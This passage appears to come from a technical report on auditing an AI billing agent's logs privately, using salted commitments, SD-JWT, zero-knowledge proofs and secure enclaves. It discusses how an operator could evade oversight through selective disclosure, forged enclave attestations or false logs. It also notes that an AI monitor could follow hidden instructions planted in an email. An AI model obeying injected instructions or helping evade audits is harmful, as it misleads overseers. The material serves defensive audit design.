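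With 16-byte salts, the eight fields need 384 bytes of hashes and salts per record, or about 393 kilobytes a day.

### Why every field needs its own salt

An RTX 5090, a graphics card made for video games, computes about 27 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so it can try all one billion nine-digit account numbers against an unsalted hash in about 37 milliseconds. (The 100 seconds given earlier assumed a much slower computer.) Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that the same card cracked passwords faster than Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X, two far more expensive chips built for AI.

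A salt has to be long. A random four-byte salt would multiply the work by 4.3 billion, but 1,000 of these cards would still finish in under two days. Fett and colleagues recommend at least 16 bytes.

The salt also has to be different for each field. If the harness used one salt for all of record 417, the clinic would reveal that salt when it disclosed the amount, and the insurer could then find the account number in 37 milliseconds.

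### Redaction receipts in the SCITT agent profile

Emirdag's draft profile takes its unsalted redaction receipts from the format it is based on, and no later version has added a salt. *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (Emirdag, 2026) has the signing program hash the original value, replace it with a marker, add a redaction receipt and sign the result. The receipt also gives the field's location, which shows an attacker what kind of value to guess.

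Salting the receipts would not be enough, because both documents also require plain hashes of the input and output of the agent and of each tool call. The hash of the input to `issue_refund` covers the account, the amount and the note. An outsider would have to guess all three, but the insurer already knows the amount. If the clinic later reveals the note, the insurer has only the account number left to guess.

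A harness can probably work around this without breaking the format by storing a random value next to the account number and treating the pair as the field's original value. The plain hash of the pair is then a salted commitment. The same method works for a tool's input if the tool ignores the extra value.

The profile also claims to support selective disclosure, because its signed header contains everything needed to recompute the chain. But the operator can withhold a record's contents only in full, which doesn't help an insurer who needs one field. Withholding them also weakens the check, because the operator's signature covers the contents too and an auditor can't verify it without them.

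*SPICE SD-CWT* (Prorock, Steele and colleagues, 2025) may be a better replacement. It adapts SD-JWT to the binary encoding that SCITT uses. Birkholz and colleagues treat the content of a SCITT statement as opaque to the service that logs it, so a custodian could accept a record containing salted hashes without being able to read the hashed fields.

### SD-JWT when the issuer is also the holder

SD-JWT became an IETF Proposed Standard, RFC 9901, in November 2025. It extends JSON Web Tokens, the signed packages of data that many websites use for logins. An issuer signs hashes of the data fields, a holder chooses which fields to reveal, and a verifier checks those fields against the signed hashes. For example, a citizen could show a shop only the date of birth from a government-issued identity document.

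The format avoids the encoding problems found in other signed records. The issuer combines the salt, name and value into one text string and hashes it. The holder later sends the identical string, so differences in how programs write values such as José or 240.0 don't matter. The issuer also shuffles the hashes so that their order doesn't reveal which field is which. The format makes records larger because it encodes each 32-byte hash as text twice, bringing it to about 61 characters.

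Unlike the citizen, the clinic controls both steps: its harness issues the record and its staff decide what to open. It may also want to hide a bad refund. Fett and colleagues advise issuers to use a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, but they consider this property inessential for the uses they have in mind. It is essential for the clinic, because if the harness could find two openings of one hash, $240 and $24, the clinic could choose between them after a complaint.

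That is a practical risk with the wrong settings. The registry of hash functions that SD-JWT refers to includes a version of SHA-256 shortened to 64 bits. Finding two inputs with the same 64-bit hash takes about four billion attempts, or less than a second of hashing on the graphics card above. The standard calls such shortened versions unfit for security, and an auditor's software should reject them.

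SD-JWT's ordinary signature doesn't cover which fields are opened. A broker who forwards record 417 to the insurer could drop the approval, and the remaining fields would still verify. To prevent this, the standard lets the holder add a second signature, called key binding, that covers the exact set of opened fields, the recipient's name and a one-time value. Auditors should ask for it, because it also proves what the clinic chose to show them.

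### Field commitments in records of AI agents

Two individual drafts from 2026 apply the method to agents. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines signed receipts for decisions to allow or refuse an agent's tool calls. An optional mode salts and hashes the fields, sorts them by name, builds a Merkle tree over them and puts only the root in the signed receipt.

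With eight fields, opening one takes three hashes, or 96 bytes, while the full list takes 256 bytes. But opening five one at a time takes 480 bytes, so the list is better for the clinic. The tree becomes worthwhile when a record has hundreds of fields, such as a conversation in which each message is a field. Opening one of 1,000 messages takes at most 320 bytes, while the full list would take 32 kilobytes.

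Sorting fields by name leaks a little information because each proof includes the field's position. If `amount` is second, exactly one hidden field comes before it alphabetically. In record 417 that field is obviously `account`, but in a record with optional fields it might be `allergy`.

*Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), the August version of the draft, corrects a claim that its field hashes were identical to SD-JWT's. It now recommends SD-JWT to anyone who works with JSON Web Tokens and doesn't need a tree. It also settles what the signature covers, because the April version gave two conflicting rules.

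Both versions let the harness derive a person's salts from one secret. Destroying that secret would erase all of a patient's salts at once, provided the clinic kept no copies.

The August version also counts an outside authority's statement, such as an approval, as independent only if the authority signed it with a key that the auditor obtained elsewhere and that the receipt's signer doesn't control. Even then, the same signed statement can appear in many receipts, because nothing ties it to one action. The clinic can solve this by having the approval system sign the hash of the account. Each refund has a new salt, so an old approval wouldn't match a new refund, and an auditor could spot a harness that reused a hash.

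In April, Farley listed eleven implementations and more than 10,000 downloads a month. Most of the software comes from Farley's own company or project, and none of the entries mentions the commitment mode. These figures are therefore not evidence that anyone discloses single fields of agent records in practice.

*Selective Disclosure for Succession Receipts* (Sabey, 2026) covers handovers in which one agent passes its authority to another, as when the clinic replaces its billing agent. Each receipt has seven committed claims, such as who hands over authority, who receives it and what made the handover legitimate, plus a commitment for each piece of evidence. A fixed selection for regulators reveals what made the handover legitimate and the supporting evidence, but hides the parties and the scope of their authority.

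The checking software gives each claim one of three labels:

- **Grounded:** the operator opened the claim and all the evidence it needs, and every check passed.
- **Disclosed:** the operator opened the claim but not all the evidence, and nothing contradicted it.
- **Undisclosed:** the claim is still hidden.

These labels are useful because, as Sabey notes, a selection can pass verification while supporting almost no claims. The approval in the clinic's record 417 would be labeled only "disclosed" until the clinic also opened the approval system's entry.

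An issuer could also commit to false claims and never open them. Sabey addresses this by checking the fully opened receipt before releasing it and advising the recipient to check it again. At the clinic, nobody independent would do either check, so an auditor could fully open a few randomly chosen records on the premises.

### Redactable signatures and BBS

In 2001 Ron Steinfeld, Laurence Bull and Yuliang Zheng proposed content extraction signatures, which let the holder of a signed document extract parts of it and produce a valid signature for them without the signer's private key. One of their schemes is essentially the signed list of commitments described above. In another, the signer signs each part separately with RSA, and the holder multiplies the signatures of the chosen parts into a single number, which takes about 256 bytes with a 2,048-bit key.

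Their most useful idea for audits is that the signer can fix which combinations of fields the holder may extract. The harness could prevent the clinic from showing the amount without the approval. SD-JWT can achieve much the same with nested fields. If the hash of the amount is inside the approval field, the clinic can't reveal the amount without also revealing the approval.

Robert Johnson, David Molnar, Dawn Song and David Wagner described redactable signatures in 2002. Their scheme uses a Merkle tree and generates the salts from a second tree of random seeds, so one seed can supply the salts for a long run of neighbouring fields.

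BBS signatures build on work that Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham published in 2004. The issuer signs all the fields with one 80-byte signature, which the holder never shows. For each recipient, the holder makes a new zero-knowledge proof of having a valid signature on the opened fields and some hidden ones. In the current design, the size of the proof depends on how many fields stay hidden:

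size of proof = 272 bytes + 32 bytes × number of hidden fields

The sizes below leave out the opened values and assume Ed25519 signatures for the methods based on hashes.

| | Salted list, as in SD-JWT | Redactable signatures | BBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays hidden | Names and values, but not the number of fields | Values, though most schemes show where something is missing | Values, but not the number of fields |
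| Can two recipients link what they received? | Yes, by the signature and the hashes | Usually | Not from the proofs |
| Size, 5 of 8 fields opened | 400 bytes before text encoding | Up to 624 bytes with a tree, about 256 with RSA | 368 bytes |
| Size, 5 of 1,000 fields opened | 32 kB | 1.7 kB with a tree, about 256 bytes with RSA | 32 kB |
| Time to check | About 0.1 ms for a short record | Similar with a tree | A few milliseconds |
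| Standard | RFC 9901, 2025 | ISO/IEC 23264-2, 2024 | Still a draft in 2025 |
| Against quantum computers | Safe with a quantum-resistant signature | The same with a tree, but RSA breaks | Forgeable, though old proofs still hide their fields |

BBS signatures let people show the same credential in many places without recipients linking the showings, but much of that benefit is lost in a log. Record 417's sequence number and place in the tree identify it to every recipient. To check its inclusion proof, an auditor also has to hash the exact signed record, which a BBS proof does not reveal. To allow that check, the clinic would have to add ordinary commitments, which recipients could link.

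SD-JWT's remedy is to issue a separate copy, with new salts, for each recipient. This suits identity documents but not logs, because an auditor should be suspicious of several signed versions of record 417.

Linking can cause harm. If the clinic shows the note to the insurer and the account number to the payment processor, the two companies can match the signatures and learn who visited the dermatologist. The clinic can forbid this in its contracts, but salted hashes don't prevent it. Salted hashes still seem the better choice for monitoring records, because auditors need to be sure they are all looking at the same log.

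Salted hashes also make it easy to prepare for quantum computers, because the clinic only has to replace the signature over the hashes. A quantum search could in principle reduce the work of finding a 16-byte salt from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴, which would probably still be impractical. The 32-byte salts that Sabey requires raise this to about 2¹²⁸ steps and add 16 bytes per field.

### Opening only the flattering parts

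Suppose the agent paid 40 refunds above $200 in November, four of them without approval. If the clinic chooses which ten to show the insurer, it can show only approved ones. If the insurer picks ten at random, there is a 70% chance that at least one will be unapproved. The insurer will find all four if it checks all 40.

The insurer can't ask for the 40 large refunds if the amounts are hidden, and it shouldn't rely on a band such as "over $200" that the harness wrote. So the clinic should open the amount of every refund, and the approval of each one above the limit. The insurer can use the sequence numbers and the outside checkpoints to check whether the clinic has left out whole records.

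A selection can also mislead within one record. If S-14 approved a refund at 10:55, after the agent had paid it at 10:42, the clinic could make the refund look properly approved by opening `approved_by` and withholding `approved_at`. The rule requires approval before payment, so without the approval time the auditor would have to call this refund undecidable under Zhao and colleagues' three verdicts.

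The verdict is the same as for a field that the harness never recorded, but here the signed hash proves that a value exists, and the clinic can reveal it at any time. If the auditor stops at "undecidable", the clinic gains by refusing to reveal the value. Fett and colleagues make the verifier responsible for ensuring that every field needed to judge a document's validity is present, and auditors should likewise ensure that every field their rule needs is present.

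If the harness leaves out the approval fields when nobody approved a refund, the clinic's software may treat the gap as normal and an auditor may not notice it. An unapproved refund should therefore have the same eight hashes as any other, with "none" as the value of each approval field. Sabey's format similarly commits to an empty list instead of omitting it.

### What the visible fields give away

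Using the same fields in every record also protects privacy. If the harness added a ninth hash only when a refund concerned a prescription, anyone could count the hashes and tell which patients were taking medication. SD-JWT allows the issuer to hide the true number of fields by adding decoys, which are random hashes that correspond to no field, but a fixed set of fields makes decoys unnecessary. Sabey rejects decoys because nobody could then tell whether the operator had disclosed every field.

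An auditor can infer the contents of some hidden fields from the disclosed ones, just as they can from unencrypted tool names and times. The signature also identifies the clinic, which can reveal something about a patient's health. Fett and colleagues give the example of a cancer research institute, whose name on a document is enough to suggest a diagnosis.

Before agreeing to open a set of fields, the clinic should check how many patients in its appointment book match them. If the times single out one person, the harness could also commit to a field containing the number of seconds between approval and payment, which is 15 in record 417. The insurer could use that number to check the order of events and ask for the exact times in a few randomly chosen records. For the other records, it would have to trust the harness's arithmetic, unless the clinic used a zero-knowledge proof to show that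 the number is correct without revealing either time.

### Deciding beforehand which fields to open

The clinic and the insurer should agree on the list before the period begins, when neither knows which records will be embarrassing. For the refund policy, the agreement could be:

1. For every record between the first and last checkpoints of the month, the clinic opens the tool's name if it is hidden. For every refund, it also opens the amount.
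2. For each refund above $200, it opens `paid_at`, `approved_by`, `approved_at` and `approved_for`.
3. The account, the note and the bank reference stay hidden unless the account hashes differ or the payment processor's list disagrees with the log. In that case, one named person at the insurer may see them.
4. The clinic has ten working days to respond.
5. A required field that is still closed after that counts as a breach of the policy. The only exceptions are a court order and an erasure that the harness recorded before the insurer's request.

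The fifth point matters most because it removes the advantage of staying silent. The exception for erasure is necessary because the clinic can't open a field after destroying its salt, but the insurer should ask the payment processor about any refund the exception covers.

The harness can put a hash of the agreement in the first record of the month, so neither side can change the list later without the other noticing. *Acta Signed Receipts* specifies a similar method for the policies that govern agents. The method hashes each policy file separately, then hashes the list of file names and their hashes. The issuer can publish the files at a web address that contains the final hash, so an auditor can download them and recompute the hash without asking the clinic which version applied.

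## Checking a rule without reading the records

Under the agreement just described, the insurer sees the amount of every refund. Amounts can be sensitive too, since someone who knows the clinic's prices can often guess the treatment. To keep them hidden, the clinic has to convince the insurer that a rule held across records the insurer can't read. For example, the clinic can give the insurer a zero-knowledge proof that every refund above $200 in Thursday's 1,024 records had a supervisor's approval. Alternatively, a program that both sides have inspected can read the records inside a secure enclave and report only whether the rule held.

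*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) sets out three properties that a zero-knowledge proof must have. An honest clinic can convince the insurer that the rule held when it did. A cheating clinic has only a negligible chance of convincing the insurer when the rule didn't hold. In either case, the insurer learns nothing about the records beyond whether the rule held.

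### What the circuit checks

The clinic and the insurer first write the rule as a circuit, which is a fixed list of equations. Some of the numbers in the equations are public, and only the clinic knows the rest.

| Public inputs | Private inputs |
|---|---|
| Root of Thursday's log, from a checkpoint the insurer holds | The 1,024 records |
| Signed root of the approval system's own log | The approvals and their inclusion proofs |
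| The $200 limit and the list of supervisors | The salts and values of the committed fields |

The circuit then does the following:

1. It hashes all 1,024 records, builds the Merkle tree and requires the result to equal the public root.
2. It hashes the salts and values of the committed fields and requires the results to match the hashes in the records.
3. It sets `large` to 1 for each refund above $200 and to 0 for every other record.
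4. It sets `approved` to 1 if the approval system's log has an earlier approval by a listed supervisor for the same account and amount, and to 0 otherwise.
5. It requires, for every record, that large × (1 − approved) = 0.

For record 417, both values are 1, so the result is 0 and the record passes. An unapproved $310 refund would give 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so the clinic could not make a valid proof.

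The circuit must also stop the clinic from setting `large` to 0 for record 417. When `large` is 0, the circuit requires that the limit minus the refund amount is not negative. But fast proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a prime number, so a negative result appears as a positive number. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that uses the prime 2,130,706,433. In that system, a limit of 20,000 cents minus a refund of 24,000 cents gives 2,130,702,433 instead of −4,000. The circuit therefore has to require that the difference is below some bound, such as 2²⁴ (16,777,216). When Solberg removed a bound of this kind from the prover and the verifier, a forged proof passed. An auditor can't detect a missing bound from the proof, so somebody has to examine the circuit.

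The clinic encodes all of its numbers as polynomials and commits to them, and the auditor tests the polynomials at a random point. The proof can be much shorter than the records because the clinic doesn't send the result of each equation. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points. Solberg draws test points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a false polynomial of that degree would pass one test with a probability of at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. In practice, a hash of the clinic's commitments determines the point, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages. Zero-knowledge systems also mix in random values so that the tested points reveal nothing about the records.

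### Why the proof has to cover every record

A circuit that rebuilds the root from all 1,024 records prevents the clinic from leaving out an unapproved refund. Proving the rule for only a few records, with an inclusion proof for each, would take much less computation. But the clinic could then leave out such a refund, just as it could when choosing which records to open, and the insurer wouldn't notice because the amounts are hidden.

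If one refund broke the rule, the clinic can prove that the other 1,023 records follow it and open the one that doesn't. The insurance contract should treat a missing proof like a field that the clinic refuses to open. Otherwise, the clinic could blame every missing proof on its software.

There is a cheaper method if the tool names are visible, because the insurer can then see which records are refunds. The harness makes a Pedersen commitment to each amount:

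C = vG + rH

Here v is the amount in cents, r is a random number, and G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. These commitments can be added and subtracted, so the insurer can compute a commitment to the difference between the limit and the amount without knowing the amount:

20,000 × G − C

The clinic then proves that both the amount and the difference lie between 0 and 2³². Gopalakrishna measured one such range proof on a single processor core. It took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check, and was 608 bytes long. A limit requires two range proofs, which the clinic can combine into one of 672 bytes. For 64 small refunds, the proofs take about 0.8 seconds of computation and 43 kilobytes. For refunds above $200, the clinic opens the approval fields as before, except for the amount.

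This reveals which refunds were large but not how large. The tradeoff seems good for the clinic, which would no longer need a circuit covering the whole log. Because Pedersen commitments are weak against quantum computers, the harness could also store a salted hash of the amount next to each commitment, and the auditor could open a few pairs at random to check that the hash and commitment agree.

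Gopalakrishna built the range proofs into a gateway for agents. In the test case, a trading agent proves that a client's order is below a $10 million limit without revealing that it is for $7.35 million. A governance team signs each rule, because a hijacked agent could otherwise register a very high limit and comply with it. Each proof also covers a one-time value and the order's reference, so nobody can reuse it for another order. The eleven tests included altered proofs, replays and unsigned rules, and the gateway rejected all of them.

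### The cost of hashes and signatures inside a proof

SHA-256 processes data in blocks of 64 bytes. With records of 512 bytes, building the tree for Thursday's log means hashing 11,262 blocks. Opening the fields and looking up the approvals brings the total to about 40,000 blocks. The total is this high because a circuit has a fixed shape and must do this work for every record, including those that aren't refunds.

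Solberg measured 2.8 microseconds per block on one workstation graphics card for BLAKE3, a hash function with the same block size as SHA-256. At that rate, 40,000 blocks would take about 0.11 seconds. SHA-256 may take longer, and the figure excludes the time to commit to the intermediate values, which Solberg has not yet measured for this circuit. A full proof would probably take seconds rather than minutes.

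Hash functions designed for circuits, such as Poseidon, reduce the work further. *ZK-ACE* (2026) reports a proof of a small statement, built on Poseidon2, that took about 15 milliseconds to make on a laptop and 2.5 milliseconds to check. The proof is 339 KiB, more than 500 times the size of the range proof above, but it needs no secret setup. To use Poseidon, the harness would have to build a second tree over the same records, because auditors and witnesses already rely on the SHA-256 root.

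Signature checks take much more computation. *zk-X509* (2026) ran them in SP1, a system that proves the execution of ordinary compiled code one processor step at a time.

| Signature scheme | Steps for a proof with three signature checks |
|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 11.8 million |
| RSA-2048 | 17.4 million |
| ECDSA P-384 | 47.8 million |

Disclosing four fields of a certificate added only about 15,000 steps, since it requires little more than hashing. Checking a P-256 signature on each of the 1,024 records inside the circuit would take about four billion steps. The clinic can avoid those steps by leaving signatures out of the circuit, which then only has to hash. The insurer checks the one signature on the root in the ordinary way.

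The same applies to approvals. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that each approval carry a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. If the approval system records those approvals in its own log and signs the log's root, the circuit can check each approval with hashes alone. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave zero-knowledge proofs about their own records to future work.

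### Proof systems for agent records

Agents often call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) presents zk-MCP, a system that audits this traffic. After a session, an agent proves to an outside audit service how many messages of each of eight types it exchanged. The messages stay private, while the counts and a Poseidon hash of each message are public. The proof's circuit requires each message to match exactly one type and adds one to that type's count.

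Jing and Qi tested the circuit on 1 to 512 messages of up to 64 bytes each. Proving time grew faster than the number of messages, but checking time stayed roughly constant. In sessions with eight messages, zk-MCP added less than 4.14% to the communication time, partly because the agent makes the proof after the session ends. The clinic's daily log is 16 times the size of the largest test.

The design has several weaknesses as an audit tool:

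- The hashes have no salt. The circuit expects messages that contain only a type, so anyone could hash the eight possible messages and identify each one.
- The agent submits the list of hashes itself, and the proof doesn't show that the list is complete. The auditor would need the other agent's list or a signed root.
- The system needs a trusted setup, a one-time procedure that creates the public parameters. Anyone who kept the secret values from this procedure could forge proofs.
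- Jing and Qi also describe proofs of how much text a model processed and of whether its output is genuine, but the circuit they specify only counts message types.

The broader goal of *VET Your Agent* (2025) is to prove that an output came from a particular agent while hiding some or all of the agent's execution trace. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *zkAgent*, which covers the model's computation and the tool results in one proof. Each tool result needs its own supporting proof, either that a given program produced it or that a web service sent it over an encrypted connection. For one run of a coding assistant, the proof took 99.74 seconds to make and 0.28 seconds to check.

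The proofs of tool results would be especially useful to the clinic. If the harness wrote "paid" when the processor had refused the refund, it could not produce a proof that the processor had replied "paid".

### Valid proofs of false records

Without such a link to the processor, the refund proof shows only that the committed records satisfy the rule, not that they are true. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns that made-up or malicious results still yield a valid proof if they conform to the policy. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a request was authorised from evidence that anyone carried it out.

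Gopalakrishna considers this gap between a record and its source a bigger limitation than proving time. In a comparison of five earlier systems for agents, four don't address it. The fifth, *Proof of Execution*, doesn't use zero-knowledge proofs and relies on a trusted recorder. To close the gap, Gopalakrishna prefers running the proving software next to the source and having the source sign the commitment. In the clinic's case, the payment processor would sign a commitment to the amount it actually paid.

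An approval can also be genuine but have had no effect on the payment. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes recording whether an approval could have stopped the action. In one class, the control software can pause the action until someone approves it. In another, the software only receives the evidence afterwards. The clinic's circuit could require the first class for every large refund, although this again depends on a program labelling the class correctly.

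### Rules that need judgement

No short list of equations can express "the agent disclosed nothing confidential." The clinic can instead prove that a particular model, given a fixed question and each record, labeled the record as containing no improper disclosure. The circuit for that proof must contain the whole model. A model with 32 billion parameters performs roughly 32 billion multiplications for each token, or word fragment, it processes.

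Until recently, this was far too slow for a daily audit. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for the seven-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a measurement of 388 seconds for a whole inference on the same model with a different system, zkLLM.

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Solberg's Sable proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, for about 6.4 cents. Anthropic introduced the other, FlashProve, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Solberg reports that FlashProve proves about 111 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 for a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 16 billion parameters per token.

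| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time compared with ordinary use | 41 to 50 times | 71 to 93 times |
| Longest text tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 18.8 MB per request |
| Main memory needed | Up to 188 GB | About 260 GB |
| Zero-knowledge | No | Yes |

The FlashProve ratio in the first row comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) and compares proving time with the time a fast server takes to read the prompt.

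By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one that follows the text. This is enough for an audit, where the model only has to answer yes or no. If each of the clinic's 1,024 records filled the 1,024-token limit, proving all the answers would take about 2.6 hours on one H100. That is practical for the clinic, though it probably takes thousands of times as much computation as proving the refund rule.

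Neither system is ready for this use. Anthropic designed FlashProve to show users which model answered them, and users already know their own prompts. The clinic would have to hide the prompt as well and prove that it came from the signed log. Sable's proofs can reveal the prompts to whoever checks them, including an auditor.

Both systems also replace the model with a version that calculates only in whole numbers. On a standard test text, the most likely next token in Sable's version matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. The original's results may not apply to the whole-number version, so the clinic would need to test that version as a monitor.

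Song avoids the substitution by proving random samples of the calculation that the server actually ran. But with the default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation without being caught. Reducing that share to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times the work. Song's guarantee also doesn't cover small changes to the output. That may be acceptable for detecting a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, but an audit's verdict may be a single word, which a small change could alter.

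Someone could instead run the monitor a second time and prove that the two hidden outputs match. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) estimates that such a proof takes 174 to 750 milliseconds, depending on output length. The proof doesn't show which model produced the outputs, so the auditor has to trust whoever ran the monitor the second time.

All these methods can also produce a valid proof for a wrong verdict. For example, the proof would still be valid if an email in the log contained hidden instructions to the monitor and the model followed them.

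### Running the check inside a secure enclave

An enclave can run the same monitor at close to normal speed. The clinic and the insurer would proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a checking program, and each compiles it from the published source and notes its hash, called the measurement.
2. The clinic loads the program into an enclave. The processor measures what it loaded and signs the measurement, a one-time value from the insurer and a public key that the enclave has just created. This is remote attestation, and the signature leads back to a key that the chip's manufacturer certified.
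3. The clinic's key server checks the attestation and sends the decryption key for Thursday's records, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.
4. The program decrypts the records, rebuilds the root and compares it with the checkpoint that the insurer supplied.
5. It applies the refund rule, or runs a monitoring model on each record.
6. It signs the verdict together with the root, the version of the rule and the insurer's one-time value.

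The insurer checks the attestation and the signature on the verdict without seeing a record. The comparison in step 4 is essential because the clinic could otherwise give a correct program a false log. The one-time value in step 6 prevents the clinic from reusing an old verdict.

noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a similar way of releasing keys, which Anthropic published with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025. A security chip measures each stage of the computer's start-up, and a key server releases keys only if the measurements match. The two companies called it a sketch of early research.

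*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses enclaves for safety tests of AI models, so that users can verify the result without the developer exposing its model or the auditor exposing sensitive test data. Its designers acknowledge that users then depend on the hardware's manufacturers.

The slowdown is small on recent hardware. In a 2024 benchmark of language models on Nvidia's H100, Jianwei Zhu, Hang Yin and colleagues found that the secure mode added less than 7% to the time for most typical queries. Most of the delay came from moving data between the processor and the graphics card, so it nearly disappeared for large models and long texts. Checking the refund rule takes only a few milliseconds of hashing.

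A model used as a monitor creates two problems that a fixed rule doesn't. Its written explanation could repeat a patient's diagnosis, so the program should release only the verdict and the numbers of any suspicious records. Its answers may also vary from run to run, so the clinic could repeat the check until the model found nothing. To prevent this, the insurer should fix the random seed in advance and accept only one verdict for each one-time value.

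Any change to the program, including a software update, changes its measurement. Gopalakrishna has the governance team sign the approved measurement the same way it signs the rule, so an operator can't quietly substitute another program. If the clinic's supplier updated the monitor every week, the insurer would have to inspect and approve each new version.

### Attacks on enclave memory

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves. An enclave encrypts everything it writes to the computer's memory chips. The researchers inserted a small circuit board between the processor and the memory to observe or redirect the encrypted data. Memory encryption on these servers is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. This let the researchers recognise or replay secret values.

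| Attack | Hardware affected | Approximate cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | $50 |
| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Newer Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |

WireTap and TEE.fail extracted attestation keys. An attacker with such a key can sign a statement that any program is running in a genuine enclave, even if there is no enclave. The TEE.fail attack also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's graphics cards.

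Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. According to noze, Nvidia's paper on secure computing with the H100 also lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope.

That answer may satisfy a company that rents computers from a large cloud provider and worries about hackers. It is much less reassuring for an audit, where the operator is a suspect and may own the machine. A clinic that ran the enclave in its own office could buy $1,000 of equipment and use it to sign any verdict it liked. The insurer shouldn't host the enclave either, because the same attack would give it the patients' records. The best choice is a cloud provider that neither side controls, although both then have to trust its staff and physical security.

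The clinic can't undo a leak of patient data, but if someone later discovers that an attestation key leaked, the clinic can rerun the check on other hardware, as long as it still has the records and the decryption keys.

### Attesting the gateway

The enclave described so far only reads finished records, so it can't detect a refund that the harness never logged. The clinic can reduce that risk by putting the payment gateway in an enclave and releasing the payment processor's password only to the attested program. That program writes a signed record of each refund before it sends the request. Kao's fixed-size record format allows for a hash of the attestation in each record, so an auditor could see what code handled record 417.

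The gateway's attestation doesn't establish where its input came from. Enclaves on Amazon's cloud, for example, have no disk or network connection of their own, so all their data passes through a host computer that the operator may control. Gopalakrishna therefore requires the enclave itself to open an encrypted connection to the source, and to recognise the source using a certificate that is part of the measured program. The host can then delay or block messages, but it can't read or change them.

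Gopalakrishna also links the attestation and the zero-knowledge proof so that nobody can replace either one. The enclave's attestation includes a hash of the commitment, the rule, the one-time value and the action, and the proof depends on a hash of the attestation. The combined design passed its tests, but only with a simulated attestation service whose secret key anyone can work out. It has not yet run on real secure hardware. In an early version, the gateway rejected every proof if nobody had registered an approved measurement, the kind of bug that could stop all refunds at the clinic.

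An attested gateway, like any other, misses refunds that bypass it. The clinic could ask the processor for a new password and use it to send refunds directly. The processor can prevent this by agreeing to accept refunds only from the attested gateway, but the auditor still needs the processor's list of payments to find refunds that the clinic paid in other ways.

### Choosing between a proof and an enclave

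| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the insurer must trust | Whoever examined the circuit and, in some systems, whoever ran the setup | The chip's manufacturer, anyone with physical access, and whoever examined the program |
| Cost of checking the refund rule | Probably seconds | Milliseconds |
| Cost of a model's judgement | About 40 to 90 times ordinary use | Usually less than 7% extra |
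| Suitable rules | Limits, dates, lists and matching fields | Anything a program or model can check |
| What happens if it fails | A flawed circuit accepts a false claim | A stolen key signs false verdicts, and the records may leak |

For the refund rule, a zero-knowledge proof is the better choice because it takes little extra computation and the clinic can't defeat it by tampering with its own computer. For a rule that needs judgement, an enclave at a neutral cloud provider is the only practical choice for now.

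The two can also work together. *INTCC* (2026) runs the processing in an attested enclave, then makes a zero-knowledge proof that the recorded trace complied with the agreed policy. The proof doesn't have to cover every low-level step, and the data's owner never sees the processor's methods. The result still depends on the enclave to record the trace correctly.

A third possibility is to compute on encrypted or split data. With fully homomorphic encryption, the insurer's computer could apply the refund rule to encrypted records and get an encrypted answer that only the clinic could decrypt. With secure multi-party computation, several organisations each hold a share of the data that looks meaningless on its own and calculate the answer together, so none of them sees the records unless enough of them collude. The clinic and its payment processor could use this to compare their lists of refunds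 without exchanging them. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both methods add significant overhead, and that much of it in multi-party computation comes from communication between the parties. Neither method by itself proves that everyone calculated honestly. In the homomorphic version, the clinic would decrypt the verdict and could lie about it, so the insurer would also need a proof of correct decryption.

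## Reporting totals and patterns without exposing individuals

The insurer's proof about refunds answers a question that someone already knew to ask. The supplier of the billing agent may have broader questions, such as which tasks go wrong most often, or whether flagged sessions are becoming more common. (A session is everything the agent does on one task.) To answer them, the supplier needs counts and patterns from many sessions, perhaps at hundreds of clinics, but no information about any particular patient.

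### Summarising sessions with language models

AI companies have a similar problem with their users' conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with Claude without having staff read them. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. Applied to the clinic's sessions, it would take five steps:

1. A small model reads each session and answers fixed questions, such as what task the agent was doing, while leaving out private details. Ordinary code extracts simple features such as the number of steps.
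2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups the answers into clusters.
3. The system drops every cluster with too few sessions or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
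5. A model checks each description and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

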